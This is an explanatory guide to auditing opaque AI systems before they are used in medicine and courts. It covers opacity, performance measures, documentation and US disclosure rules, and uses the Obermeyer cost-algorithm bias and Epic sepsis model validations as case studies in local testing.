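# How professionals should audit opaque AI systems before using them in medicine, courts and other high-stakes work

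## What makes an AI system opaque, and what is a pre-deployment audit?

Doctors use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to look for fractures on X-rays and tumours on scans. Some American judges see a computed score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and banks have relied on statistical models for longer than either profession. In all these settings a qualified person acts on a system's output, often without being able to tell how the system produced it from its inputs. Such a system is opaque, or a "black box". A pre-deployment audit is a structured, documented examination of a system for a stated use. It takes place before anyone relies on the system and ends in a decision to use, restrict or reject it.

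Whether an AI system is opaque depends on what a particular person knows about it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", and *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* applies this definition to machine learning. The same program can therefore be opaque to the judge who reads its score and clear to the engineer who wrote it.

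Discussions of who should know what about an AI system involve four parties. The developer is the organisation that builds the system and can change it. The deploying organisation is the hospital, court or bank that uses it. The professional user is the doctor, judge or other qualified person who acts on the output, and the person affected is the patient, defendant or borrower whom the decision concerns. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) distinguish those who can modify the system after an audit from those who can only change how it is used. For example, a hospital whose fracture detector does badly on images from portable machines cannot retrain the detector, but it can stop using it on those images.

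Sometimes two companies share the developer's role. For example, a firm may build a medical chatbot around a language model that it rents from a larger supplier. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a review of 58 publications on AI audits, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) note that such a firm may bear responsibility for failures while having little control over the underlying technology. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit of such a firm is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it builds on.

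### Secrecy, lack of training, complexity

Some systems are opaque because the developer keeps the details secret. A risk score might come from a dozen questions with points attached, which any judge could follow, but the court couldn't see how the score was calculated if the vendor treated the formula as a trade secret. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity, and it doesn't require publication. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details of the most advanced systems are legitimately confidential, and propose that auditors inspect them under strict non-disclosure terms.

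Outsiders usually get much less access than that. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) observed in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that external auditors could see only a model's outputs, because developers often protect training data and intermediate versions as trade secrets. Auditors have black-box access if they can only submit inputs and see outputs, and white-box access if they can inspect the code and parameters. A public body that rents a commercial language model over the internet has black-box access, as *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) points out in its study of policing.

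A system can also be opaque because its user lacks the training to understand it, even when the developer hides nothing. Suppose a medical journal prints the full equation of a risk model, with a coefficient for age and another for blood pressure. A doctor who has never learned what a coefficient is can't read the equation, but could take a course or, more easily, ask a statistician to explain it. The statistician also needs the doctor's help to know which mistakes matter to patients. Davis and colleagues cite a 2020 proposal for auditing radiology systems in which a radiologist and a data scientist sit together for hours and read every case that the AI got wrong.

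Complexity is the hardest of the three to remove. Beisbart (2026) notes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that even computer scientists often have trouble explaining why an AI application gave one answer and not another. They have the technical training, and some of them work for the developer and have full access to the system. A simpler model would help them, as would a reliable method for translating what a complex model has learned into terms that people can follow. If a vendor hands over the full contents of a complex model, the model is no longer secret, but the hospital still can't interpret the several million numbers it receives.

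### Why the designers cannot read the rules off the model

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, but in deep learning, the technique behind most current AI systems, they write a procedure that searches for the rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a neural network as layers of small calculating units, loosely modelled on neurons, with a numerical strength, or weight, for each connection between units. During training, the procedure gives the network an example, such as an X-ray, compares its answer with the correct label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times until the answers are good enough and the developer freezes the weights. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) likens the weights to knobs and explains that the engineer chooses the architecture, the data and the measure of error,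 while a numerical optimiser turns every knob.

The designers may therefore have little idea what the model learned, even though they know exactly how it learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, opens with this point. Anyone with white-box access can print all the weights, but no single weight stands for a rule such as "a dark line across the bone means a fracture". Whatever plays the role of that rule is spread over many weights, each of which also contributes to other things. In image models, researchers have found early layers that respond to edges and deeper ones that respond to more complex patterns. In some language models, they have found single units that keep track of quotation marks or brackets. Such partial findings are far from explaining why a model classified a particular scan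 as normal.

In November 2026, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested whether an AI system could tell what other networks had learned by reading their weights. Ahmed trained image classifiers that were tiny by current standards, with about 125,000 parameters each, and gave every weight as text to the language model Claude Opus 5.5. The model had no tools and could not run the networks. Its local arithmetic was good. It worked out that one network's training had stopped after about three steps, and in networks trained on a well-known collection of photographs it found the pattern that separates vehicles from animals.

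The model often misinterpreted the numbers. It mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photographs, and labeled one output "frog" although that output's strongest feature responded mostly to trees. When Ahmed changed the order of the output labels, the model still found the two groups but misinterpreted every pair of classes it tried to interpret, which suggests that it was recalling the usual order of a familiar dataset. When he scrambled the weights so that the network was useless, the model's best guess was still the same dataset, with 45% confidence.

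Most of these were single runs with one model, and other work from the same month is more encouraging. Ahmed summarises a report by Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra identified the game that a small network had learned to play, and repaired a failing control network by editing 3.5% of its weights. *WeightBench* (2026), a test suite for this skill, finds that the ability is real but in its "infant phase". The models that hospitals and courts might use are often far larger than Ahmed's, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters. Auditors today cannot rely on extracting a model's rules from its weights, either by eye or with an AI assistant.

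### What a professional might want to know

Professionals can get much of what they need without reading an AI system's weights. Someone who asks "How does it work?" can be asking for at least four different things, and the obstacles to providing each are different.

A system's intended use is the task, population, setting and users for which the developer says the system is suitable. The documentation should state it. Raji and colleagues illustrate its importance with the tongue depressor, which differs from an ice-lolly stick only in its intended use. They add that the same algorithm might have drastically different risks if it is used to identify tumours rather than cats.

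A professional may also ask which patients or defendants were in the training data, where and in which years the data were collected, and who supplied the correct answers. The professional may also ask about the target variable, which is the quantity the model learned to predict. A judge may want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, while the model learned to predict whether the police will make another arrest. Only the developer can answer these questions for certain, so the usual obstacle is secrecy.

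A tester can measure how well the system performs with only black-box access, provided they have suitable cases with known answers. This is as easy for a system whose workings nobody understands as for a simple one.

Complexity makes it especially hard to know how a system reaches an output. Liu and colleagues give the example of a system that might learn to diagnose skin cancer from the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The system could score very well on pictures from clinics that mark their patients' skin. Liu and colleagues count even its correct answers as errors when it reaches them this way, because they indicate a high risk of wrong answers later. It is disputed whether a professional must know how a system reaches its outputs or may rely on a long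 record of correct answers.

### The basic measures of performance

An example makes the usual measures easier to follow. A hospital tests a fracture detector on 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which show a fracture. The system correctly flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900.

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that the system correctly leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900, or 90%.
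- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 90 of 180, or 50%, and it depends on how common the condition is.
- Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so that among patients to whom a well-calibrated system gives a 20% risk, about one in five has the condition.
- The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

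Developers often report the AUC first, since it summarizes a model's ranking ability in one number. But halving every probability a model produced would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, and a doctor who took the probabilities at face value would underestimate every patient's risk. A hospital also can't tell from the AUC how many fractures the system will miss at the score chosen as the cut-off for an alarm.

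### What counts as an audit

*AI auditing* (2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against "articulated expectations", with accountability as its aim. Independence means that the assessors operate separately from the team that built the system. A hospital's own staff can therefore audit a product the hospital has bought, though the hospital then has reasons to want a good result. Articulated expectations are stated requirements, such as at least 90% sensitivity on the hospital's own emergency X-rays. Accountability means that the findings affect a decision about the system.

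Raji and colleagues note that external audits tend to come after launch, when a system has already harmed people, whereas an audit before launch can still lead the organisation to abandon the project. They propose an internal audit by the developer's employees, who have access that outsiders lack. But Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outside parties and the public do not regard internal audits as independent.

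People use the word "audit" loosely. Brundage and colleagues separate verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses a system's properties, and say an audit can include both. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "assurance" rather than "audit" for an examination of both the technology and the process behind it, on the grounds that "audit" suggests punishment after the event. Davis and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 58 publications they reviewed used the word "auditor". They compare AI audits with aerospace practice, which requires independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from the same level as the requirement. This last condition means that a claim about a whole system, including its scanner, its software and the doctor using it, needs a test of the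 whole system. Davis and colleagues fault an audit of melanoma classifiers for measuring only the models.

A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of test cases. It may well form part of the evidence in an audit, but an audit covers much more. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) warns that a benchmark score gives only a limited view of how the broader system behaves, and that failures can also come from data collection or from how an organisation connects the model to its other systems.

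Regulatory clearance allows a developer to sell a product for its stated use. The European Union's AI Act, for example, provides for a conformity assessment of high-risk systems before they reach the market. In certain cases an independent organisation, called a notified body, examines the technical documentation and the development process. Clearance does not establish whether the product suits a particular hospital. According to Liu and colleagues, the developer defines the intended use, and the user decides whether it matches the clinical task.

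An audit also differs from reviewing a single output. A doctor who overrules the system on one scan has caught one error, but one scan cannot reveal a failure mode, a term Liu and colleagues reserve for a tendency to err repeatedly under particular conditions. To discover that the system misses fractures in most patients with metal implants, for example, someone has to collect the cases and compare them.

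None of this requires the system to be transparent. Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity for systematic, independent evaluation, whether or not anyone can explain the system's outputs. They link it to factors such as documentation, traceable data and access to logs. But an audit can also lend credibility to an inadequate system, which *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of the software that interprets DNA evidence, calls "audit washing". It cites audits of hiring software in New York City that could comply with the city's law while assessing bias incompletely.

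Even a sound audit applies only to one version of a system at one date. Models, the surrounding software and users' habits all change. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors record the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding expire automatically when any of those conditions fails.

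## What should a professional learn from the documents before testing anything?

An audit can start with the documents, because reading takes far less work than testing. These documents include the user manual, the developer's technical documentation, published studies and, for a regulated product, the regulator's public summary. A hospital that collects 1,000 X-rays of children for a trial has wasted its effort if the manual limits the product to adults. Reading can also reveal a badly chosen target variable, which testing easily misses.

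The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025, updated February 2026) is a checklist that doctors can use without deep technical expertise. It covers five domains: the clinical use and user, the relevance of the training and validation data, risks and their mitigation, performance, and fit with the workflow, including later monitoring. Each domain includes warning signs, most of which are gaps in the documentation. The guide sets no pass marks, so a hospital still has to decide, for example, how many missed fractures it can accept.

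### Intended use

A good statement of intended use is specific and includes what the user should do with the output. For a fracture detector it might read "flags possible wrist fractures on X-rays of adults in emergency departments, for radiologists who also read every image". The AMA gives "for clinicians in the ambulatory setting" as an example of too broad a description. A buyer can't tell from such a phrase which patients or tasks the developer tested, and will find it hard to hold the developer accountable if the system performs badly.

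The intended use can also be narrower than a buyer expects. According to the AMA, the most common type of detection software in American radiology only does triage. It moves urgent scans up the queue without marking anything on the image, and a physician must still read the scans. A department that treated unflagged scans as normal would be using the software for diagnosis, and studies of how well it sorts a queue would not show whether that was safe.

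The documents should also give the product's regulatory status. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many low- and moderate-risk devices as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, and the American Medical Association notes that this doesn't always require clinical testing. The FDA exempts some products from review before sale.

### The target variable

Developers should say exactly what quantity the model learned to predict, how they measured it and over what period. "A fracture that two radiologists agreed on" is a good answer, but "high-risk patients" is a bad one because it doesn't say what was measured. The AMA guide tells physicians to find out which reference standard supplied the correct answers and whether the outcomes in the evaluation match their own goals.

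The best-known example of a bad target is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used in the 2010s to choose patients for programmes that gave people with complex needs extra nursing support and easier appointments. The algorithm calculated a risk score from a year of insurance records. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied its use at one hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Patients there who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and those above the 55th went to their own doctor for a decision.

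The hospital wanted to find the sickest patients, but the developer had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. Sick people usually cost more, so spending looks like a reasonable stand-in for illness. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, using diagnoses and laboratory results to measure how ill each person was. At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients.

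The algorithm did not use race as an input. The gap arose because it predicted spending, and Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Accurate predictions therefore gave Black patients lower scores. All the patients had insurance, but many faced other obstacles to care, such as transport and time off work. The researchers also discuss distrust between patients and doctors.

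Suppose a model predicts that two patients will each cost $8,000, and both do. One has three chronic conditions, and the other has five but sees a doctor less often. A tester who compared predicted with actual spending would find good calibration, even for Black and White patients separately, because the two groups had roughly the same costs at a given score. Even a test on a hospital's own patients would miss the problem if the testers used spending as the correct answer. The researchers found it because they also compared the scores with patients' health.

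Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if equally sick patients had had equal chances of qualifying automatically for help, the share of Black patients in the group that qualified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same kind of data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The developer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a score that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

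Spending is still a suitable target for some purposes, such as planning an insurer's budget. Counting chronic conditions can also miss illness, because a person who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. An auditor can ask who might have the real problem but be missed by the developer's measure. For the cost algorithm, those were sick people who got little care.

### The training data

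Next, a professional should learn where the training data came from. A good description gives the hospitals or types of hospital, the years, the patients' ages, sexes and ethnic groups, and the share of cases with the condition. It also gives the number of separate patients, not just the number of images, since 50,000 images could come from 50,000 people or from 2,000 people who each had 25 scans.

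The AMA adds questions for particular specialties. A neurologist should check whether a stroke model was trained on data from community emergency departments as well as specialist stroke centres, and on patients examined later as well as those who arrived at once. A family doctor using software that predicts hospital admissions should find out whether it was trained on older adults with several chronic illnesses, on children or on a broader population.

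A system may still be worth testing when its training data doesn't match the local patients. A model trained in Boston may work perfectly well in Leeds, and only tests on local cases can show whether it does. Testers can use the description of the training data to decide which groups to look at first. If the data included hardly anyone over 80, a hospital with many such patients should collect enough of their cases to measure performance for them separately.

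### Inputs, exclusions and version

A developer should list every input the system requires, with its units and format, and explain what happens when one is missing. Even a very accurate model can't warn anyone at admission if it needs a blood result that the laboratory returns after six hours. Some models replace a missing value with an average and display the score as usual, so a doctor may trust the score without knowing that one of its inputs was a guess.

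The list can also show that a system depends on the decision it is meant to inform. Suppose an infection alert uses antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so some of the alert's correct answers would come too late to help.

Exclusions are the patients and conditions for which the developer advises against using the system, such as children or patients in intensive care. The AMA rightly treats a complete lack of exclusions as a warning sign, because no developer can have tested every kind of patient. An auditor should also check which cases the studies excluded. If researchers removed blurred X-rays before they measured sensitivity, the result applies only to clear ones, but a busy emergency department produces many blurred ones.

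Version numbers show whether the evidence applies to the product on sale. A good answer gives the current version, when it was trained, what has changed since the last one, and which version each study tested. If the published study tested version 2 and the hospital is buying version 4, the study is evidence about a different product. The AMA also advises physicians to find out how the vendor will tell them about updates, and who in their own organisation reviews and approves each one.

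### Earlier validation, its funding and known failures

Developers often describe a product as "validated", which can mean several things. In internal validation, they test the model on cases held back from the same source as the training data. In external validation, the cases come from somewhere else. A retrospective study uses old records, while a prospective one follows patients as they arrive, with the system running in real conditions. The AMA's warning signs include the word "validated" without further detail, studies that are only retrospective, and reports that emphasise a single figure such as accuracy.

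A good report gives sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off the hospital will use, breaks them down by patient group, and compares the system with current practice. The right balance between sensitivity and specificity depends on the task. The AMA suggests that emergency triage should favour sensitivity, even if staff must handle more false alarms.

Who paid for a study matters because the funder often influences where the system is tested, what it is compared with and whether the results are published. Company funding doesn't make a result wrong, and few others will pay to test a commercial product. A hospital can ask the developer for a list of all the studies it has run, including unpublished ones, and give more weight to those by researchers with no stake in the result.

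It also helps to know how the vendor earns its money. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot, companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments, and part of their pay comes from the savings on denials. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, which rose to 84% after human clinical review. These figures don't show that the payment scheme caused the AI's low approval rate, but anyone relying on the system would want to know about both the scheme and the rate.

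Finally, the developer should list known failures in terms a doctor can recognise, such as "misses more fractures when the patient wears a cast". The AMA warns against claims of "no notable biases" made without results for separate groups. An empty list probably means that nobody looked for failures or that the developer chose not to disclose them.

### Model cards and datasheets

Two standard formats cover most of these questions. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed the first in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a document of a page or two that lists a trained model's version, intended and unsuitable uses, training and test data, performance measures, and ethical concerns. The most useful part is the results for separate groups, and for combinations of groups such as older women, because a good average can hide a bad result for some of them.

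A datasheet describes the data instead of the model. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed it in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, what uses they would advise against, and who maintains it. One datasheet can serve many models that use the same data.

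Both formats depend on the developer's honesty and knowledge, since no outsider has to check what the developer writes. Even when a card is complete and accurate, the reader may still have to spot a problem. A card for the health-cost algorithm might have stated truthfully that the model predicts next year's spending, and shown that it does so accurately, but the hospital would still have had to notice that spending was the wrong thing to predict.

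### What US rules make developers disclose

The FDA's role in medical software depends partly on whether a doctor can check the software's reasoning. Congress decided in 2016 that some decision-support software is not a medical device, which leaves it outside FDA review. To qualify for this exemption, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, and must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

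The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains this last condition. It recommends that developers state the intended use, users and patients, list the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation. For each patient, the software should also show the doctor the facts behind its recommendation and any that are missing. A program that suggests a blood thinner could show the patient's heart rhythm, age and kidney function next to the guideline it applied, so the doctor could check each step. A program that shows only "72% risk of sepsis" gives the doctor nothing to review. In an emergency, the doctor may have no time to review even a full explanation.

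Software that fails the test is a device, so FDA rules for devices may apply, but it isn't banned. If software passes, the FDA doesn't examine it, so nobody at the agency has checked the documents the doctor is supposed to rely on. The 2026 revision also lets more software avoid review in practice. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

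A second set of rules covered electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a voluntary certification programme for this software. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of US hospitals use certified products. Since January 2025, the rule known as HTI-1 has required developers to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool in their certified software. Nonalgorithmic's list includes who built and funded the tool, its intended use, training data, known risks, validation and monitoring plans. People in the industry called this the model-card requirement. It applied only to tools that developers supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes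 Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains, so a fracture detector that a hospital bought separately was never covered.

HHS abolished the requirement in October 2026. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers no longer have to display the source attributes, keep them up to date or apply risk management to their predictive tools. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

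ONC's main reason was that doctors rarely opened the cards while treating patients. It also argued that compliance discouraged investment and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investor newsletter that welcomes the change, adds that ONC had seen no benefits to justify the cost. HHS expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, but most of the criteria it removes have nothing to do with AI.

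A large majority of commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some said the cards' main readers were the committees that choose, buy and monitor software, not bedside doctors. This is a strong objection. A committee may read a card only once, before the purchase, so ONC's evidence about busy doctors doesn't show whether committees found the cards useful. The requirement had also been in force for less than two years.

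FDA review and the discrimination rule fill only part of the gap. Many decision-support tools in health records fall outside FDA review, as Nonalgorithmic notes. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Hospitals keep this duty even as developers lose theirs to tell them what is in the software.

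HHS made the opposite decision on privacy and security. It had also proposed removing all 13 of those criteria, but kept them after health-care providers objected that they would have to verify the features themselves. Small and rural providers were especially worried because they have little power to get such features into a contract. Gayed defends the distinction by arguing that buyers can't easily verify security, whereas the market can decide how vendors explain their AI. But a small hospital can't easily verify a model's training data either, and it has no more bargaining power when it asks for that information.

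### How much developers disclose

Makers of FDA-cleared products publish less than the checklist calls for. Lin, Jain and colleagues read the public summaries of 691 devices cleared up to 2023 for *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). They found no study design in 47% of the summaries, no training sample size in 53%, and no demographic information in 96%.

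*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) covers 1,012 devices up to the end of 2024 and scores each device's summary out of 17 for details about the model, its data and its performance. The average score was 3.3, and more than half of the summaries gave no performance figure. Scores rose by only about 0.9 points after 2021, when the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published principles of good practice for machine learning in medical devices.

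A developer may have given the FDA much more in confidence, so a gap in the public summary doesn't prove the information is missing. The hospital should ask the developer for it before signing anything. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every model update. If the vendor still won't name the target variable or the source of the training data, the hospital can reject the product without testing it.

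## How accurate will the system be on the cases it will actually meet?

A developer's accuracy figures describe the developer's test cases, and results on a hospital's own patients are often worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) cites a review of deep-learning systems in radiology, which found that most lost at least some accuracy when researchers tried them on outside data, and many lost enough to matter to patients. A hospital can measure a system's accuracy by testing it on cases from the place where staff will use it, which is called local validation.

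### Why performance changes between sites

The patients may differ from those the system was developed on. Children's wrists, for example, have growth plates, bands of cartilage that can resemble fractures on an X-ray. Toma and Yusupov report that classifiers trained on patients of mixed ages can fail completely on children's wrists because they flag so many healthy ones as fractured.

Equipment can also affect accuracy, since X-ray machines differ in contrast and sharpness. A model may even learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, as Toma and Yusupov say some pneumonia detectors did.

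Staff also record the same facts in different ways. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, point out that a less specific diagnosis code or a laboratory result in different units changes a model's input even though the patient is the same. They cite a model that predicts heavy bleeding after childbirth and had performed well where it was developed. Its AUC was only 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere, but rose to 0.75 after researchers refitted it to the local data.

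The rarer a disease is, the less staff can trust an alert, even when the system detects the disease equally well everywhere. Suppose a system flags 90% of patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). If a hospital runs it on 1,000 patients, of whom 2% have the disease, it flags 18 of the 20 sick patients and 98 of the 980 others, so 18 of 116 alerts are right, or about 16%. At a hospital where 20% have the disease, it flags 180 of the 200 sick patients and 80 of the 800 others, so 180 of 260 alerts are right, or about 69%. A doctor used to the second hospital would trust the alerts at the first far too much.

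Finally, hospitals and researchers may disagree about which patients count as having a condition. This was much of the problem with a widely used model for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems is the largest American vendor of electronic health records. The company built its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it throughout the stay. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

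In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They examined the scores of 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%, under a definition close to the ones federal agencies use. The scores predicted sepsis with an AUC of 0.63.

At the hospital's cut-off score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already spotted many of those cases. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 flagged.

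University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Singh's explanation for the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Singh said that Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients, but did not claim that Epic had miscalculated.

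In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested this explanation on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge and 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they used only scores from before staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment, such as a blood culture or antibiotics. Some of the fall could be because less data was available early in a stay. But antibiotic orders were among the model's inputs, so its scores also depended partly on what doctors already suspected.

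Other hospitals also got disappointing results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined three studies of the model in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* and obtained an average AUC of 0.65. Within a single network of nine hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. But outside tests sometimes support developers' figures. Epic's model for predicting patient deterioration averaged 0.79 in outside tests, against 0.80 in Epic's own.

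### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. The new version beat the old one at every site, and its AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 was in line with Epic's figure of 0.83 to 0.86. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's cut-off at the score that caught 60% of cases.

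| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Cut-off that caught 60% of cases | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The cut-offs also varied widely, and Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used Emory's cut-off of 37. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at spotting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is more common at specialist centres such as Michigan.

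These figures exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic warns that its scores are unreliable for them. At Michigan, those patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of the total. Doctors may need less help with patients who are already septic on arrival, but a hospital that expected the model to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases would be overestimating it.

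By August 2025, 95 health-care organisations were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the original.

### Silent trials

A hospital can test a system on old records, but a silent trial is more realistic. In a silent trial, the system runs on live patient data and the hospital records its outputs without showing them to staff. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that this captures the real mix of cases, the variation between images and the daily workflow, which old data may not. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an X-ray system in the British health service that ran silently first, and the results were used to decide how to configure it.

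Hiding the system's alerts from staff during a test also keeps the alerts from affecting the outcomes used to judge it. In the study by Wong and colleagues, staff could see the new model's alerts. An alert might have prompted a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture, and both orders counted towards the study's definition of sepsis, so a false alarm could have been counted as a correct prediction. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

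*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a large silent trial of the second version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The researchers first trained the model on about 250,000 of Mass General Brigham's own encounters. The model then scored patients every 15 minutes over 198,494 new encounters between March and August 2024, and the researchers compared the scores with three official definitions of sepsis.

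Among the same patients, there were 5,832 sepsis cases under the definition most common in research, 3,881 under the one for public health surveillance and 2,366 under the one for hospital quality reporting. The same model's AUC was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. A hospital therefore has to choose its definition before it looks at the results, or it may be tempted to pick the most flattering one. The AUC also varied between departments. For sepsis within the next eight hours, under the research definition, it was 0.90 in emergency departments but 0.76 in intensive care, where patients are harder to tell apart because almost all of them are very ill.

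There is no standard way to run a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review that found inconsistent terms and reporting, and no formal guidance. A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to alerts or whether patients will do better, because nobody acts on the outputs.

### Checking the probabilities and choosing a cut-off

*The AI purchase your practice cannot evaluate (and what to check)* (Chauhan, 2026), a doctor's advice to small practices, says that a model's ranking of patients usually carries over to new places but its calibration seldom does. The claim about ranking is too optimistic, given how poorly the original Epic model ranked patients. The claim about calibration follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a clinic where 4% of patients deteriorate uses a model from a hospital where 20% do. If nothing else differs, a clinic patient given a 50% risk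 by the model really has a risk of about 14%.

To check calibration, a tester sorts the patients by predicted risk, divides them into perhaps ten groups, and compares the average prediction in each group with the share who had the condition. If 500 patients have an average predicted risk of 10% and only 20 of them (4%) have the condition, the system overstates the risk in that range, and the hospital can ask the developer to rescale the scores. Some scores aren't probabilities. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 from the sepsis model doesn't mean a 60% risk.

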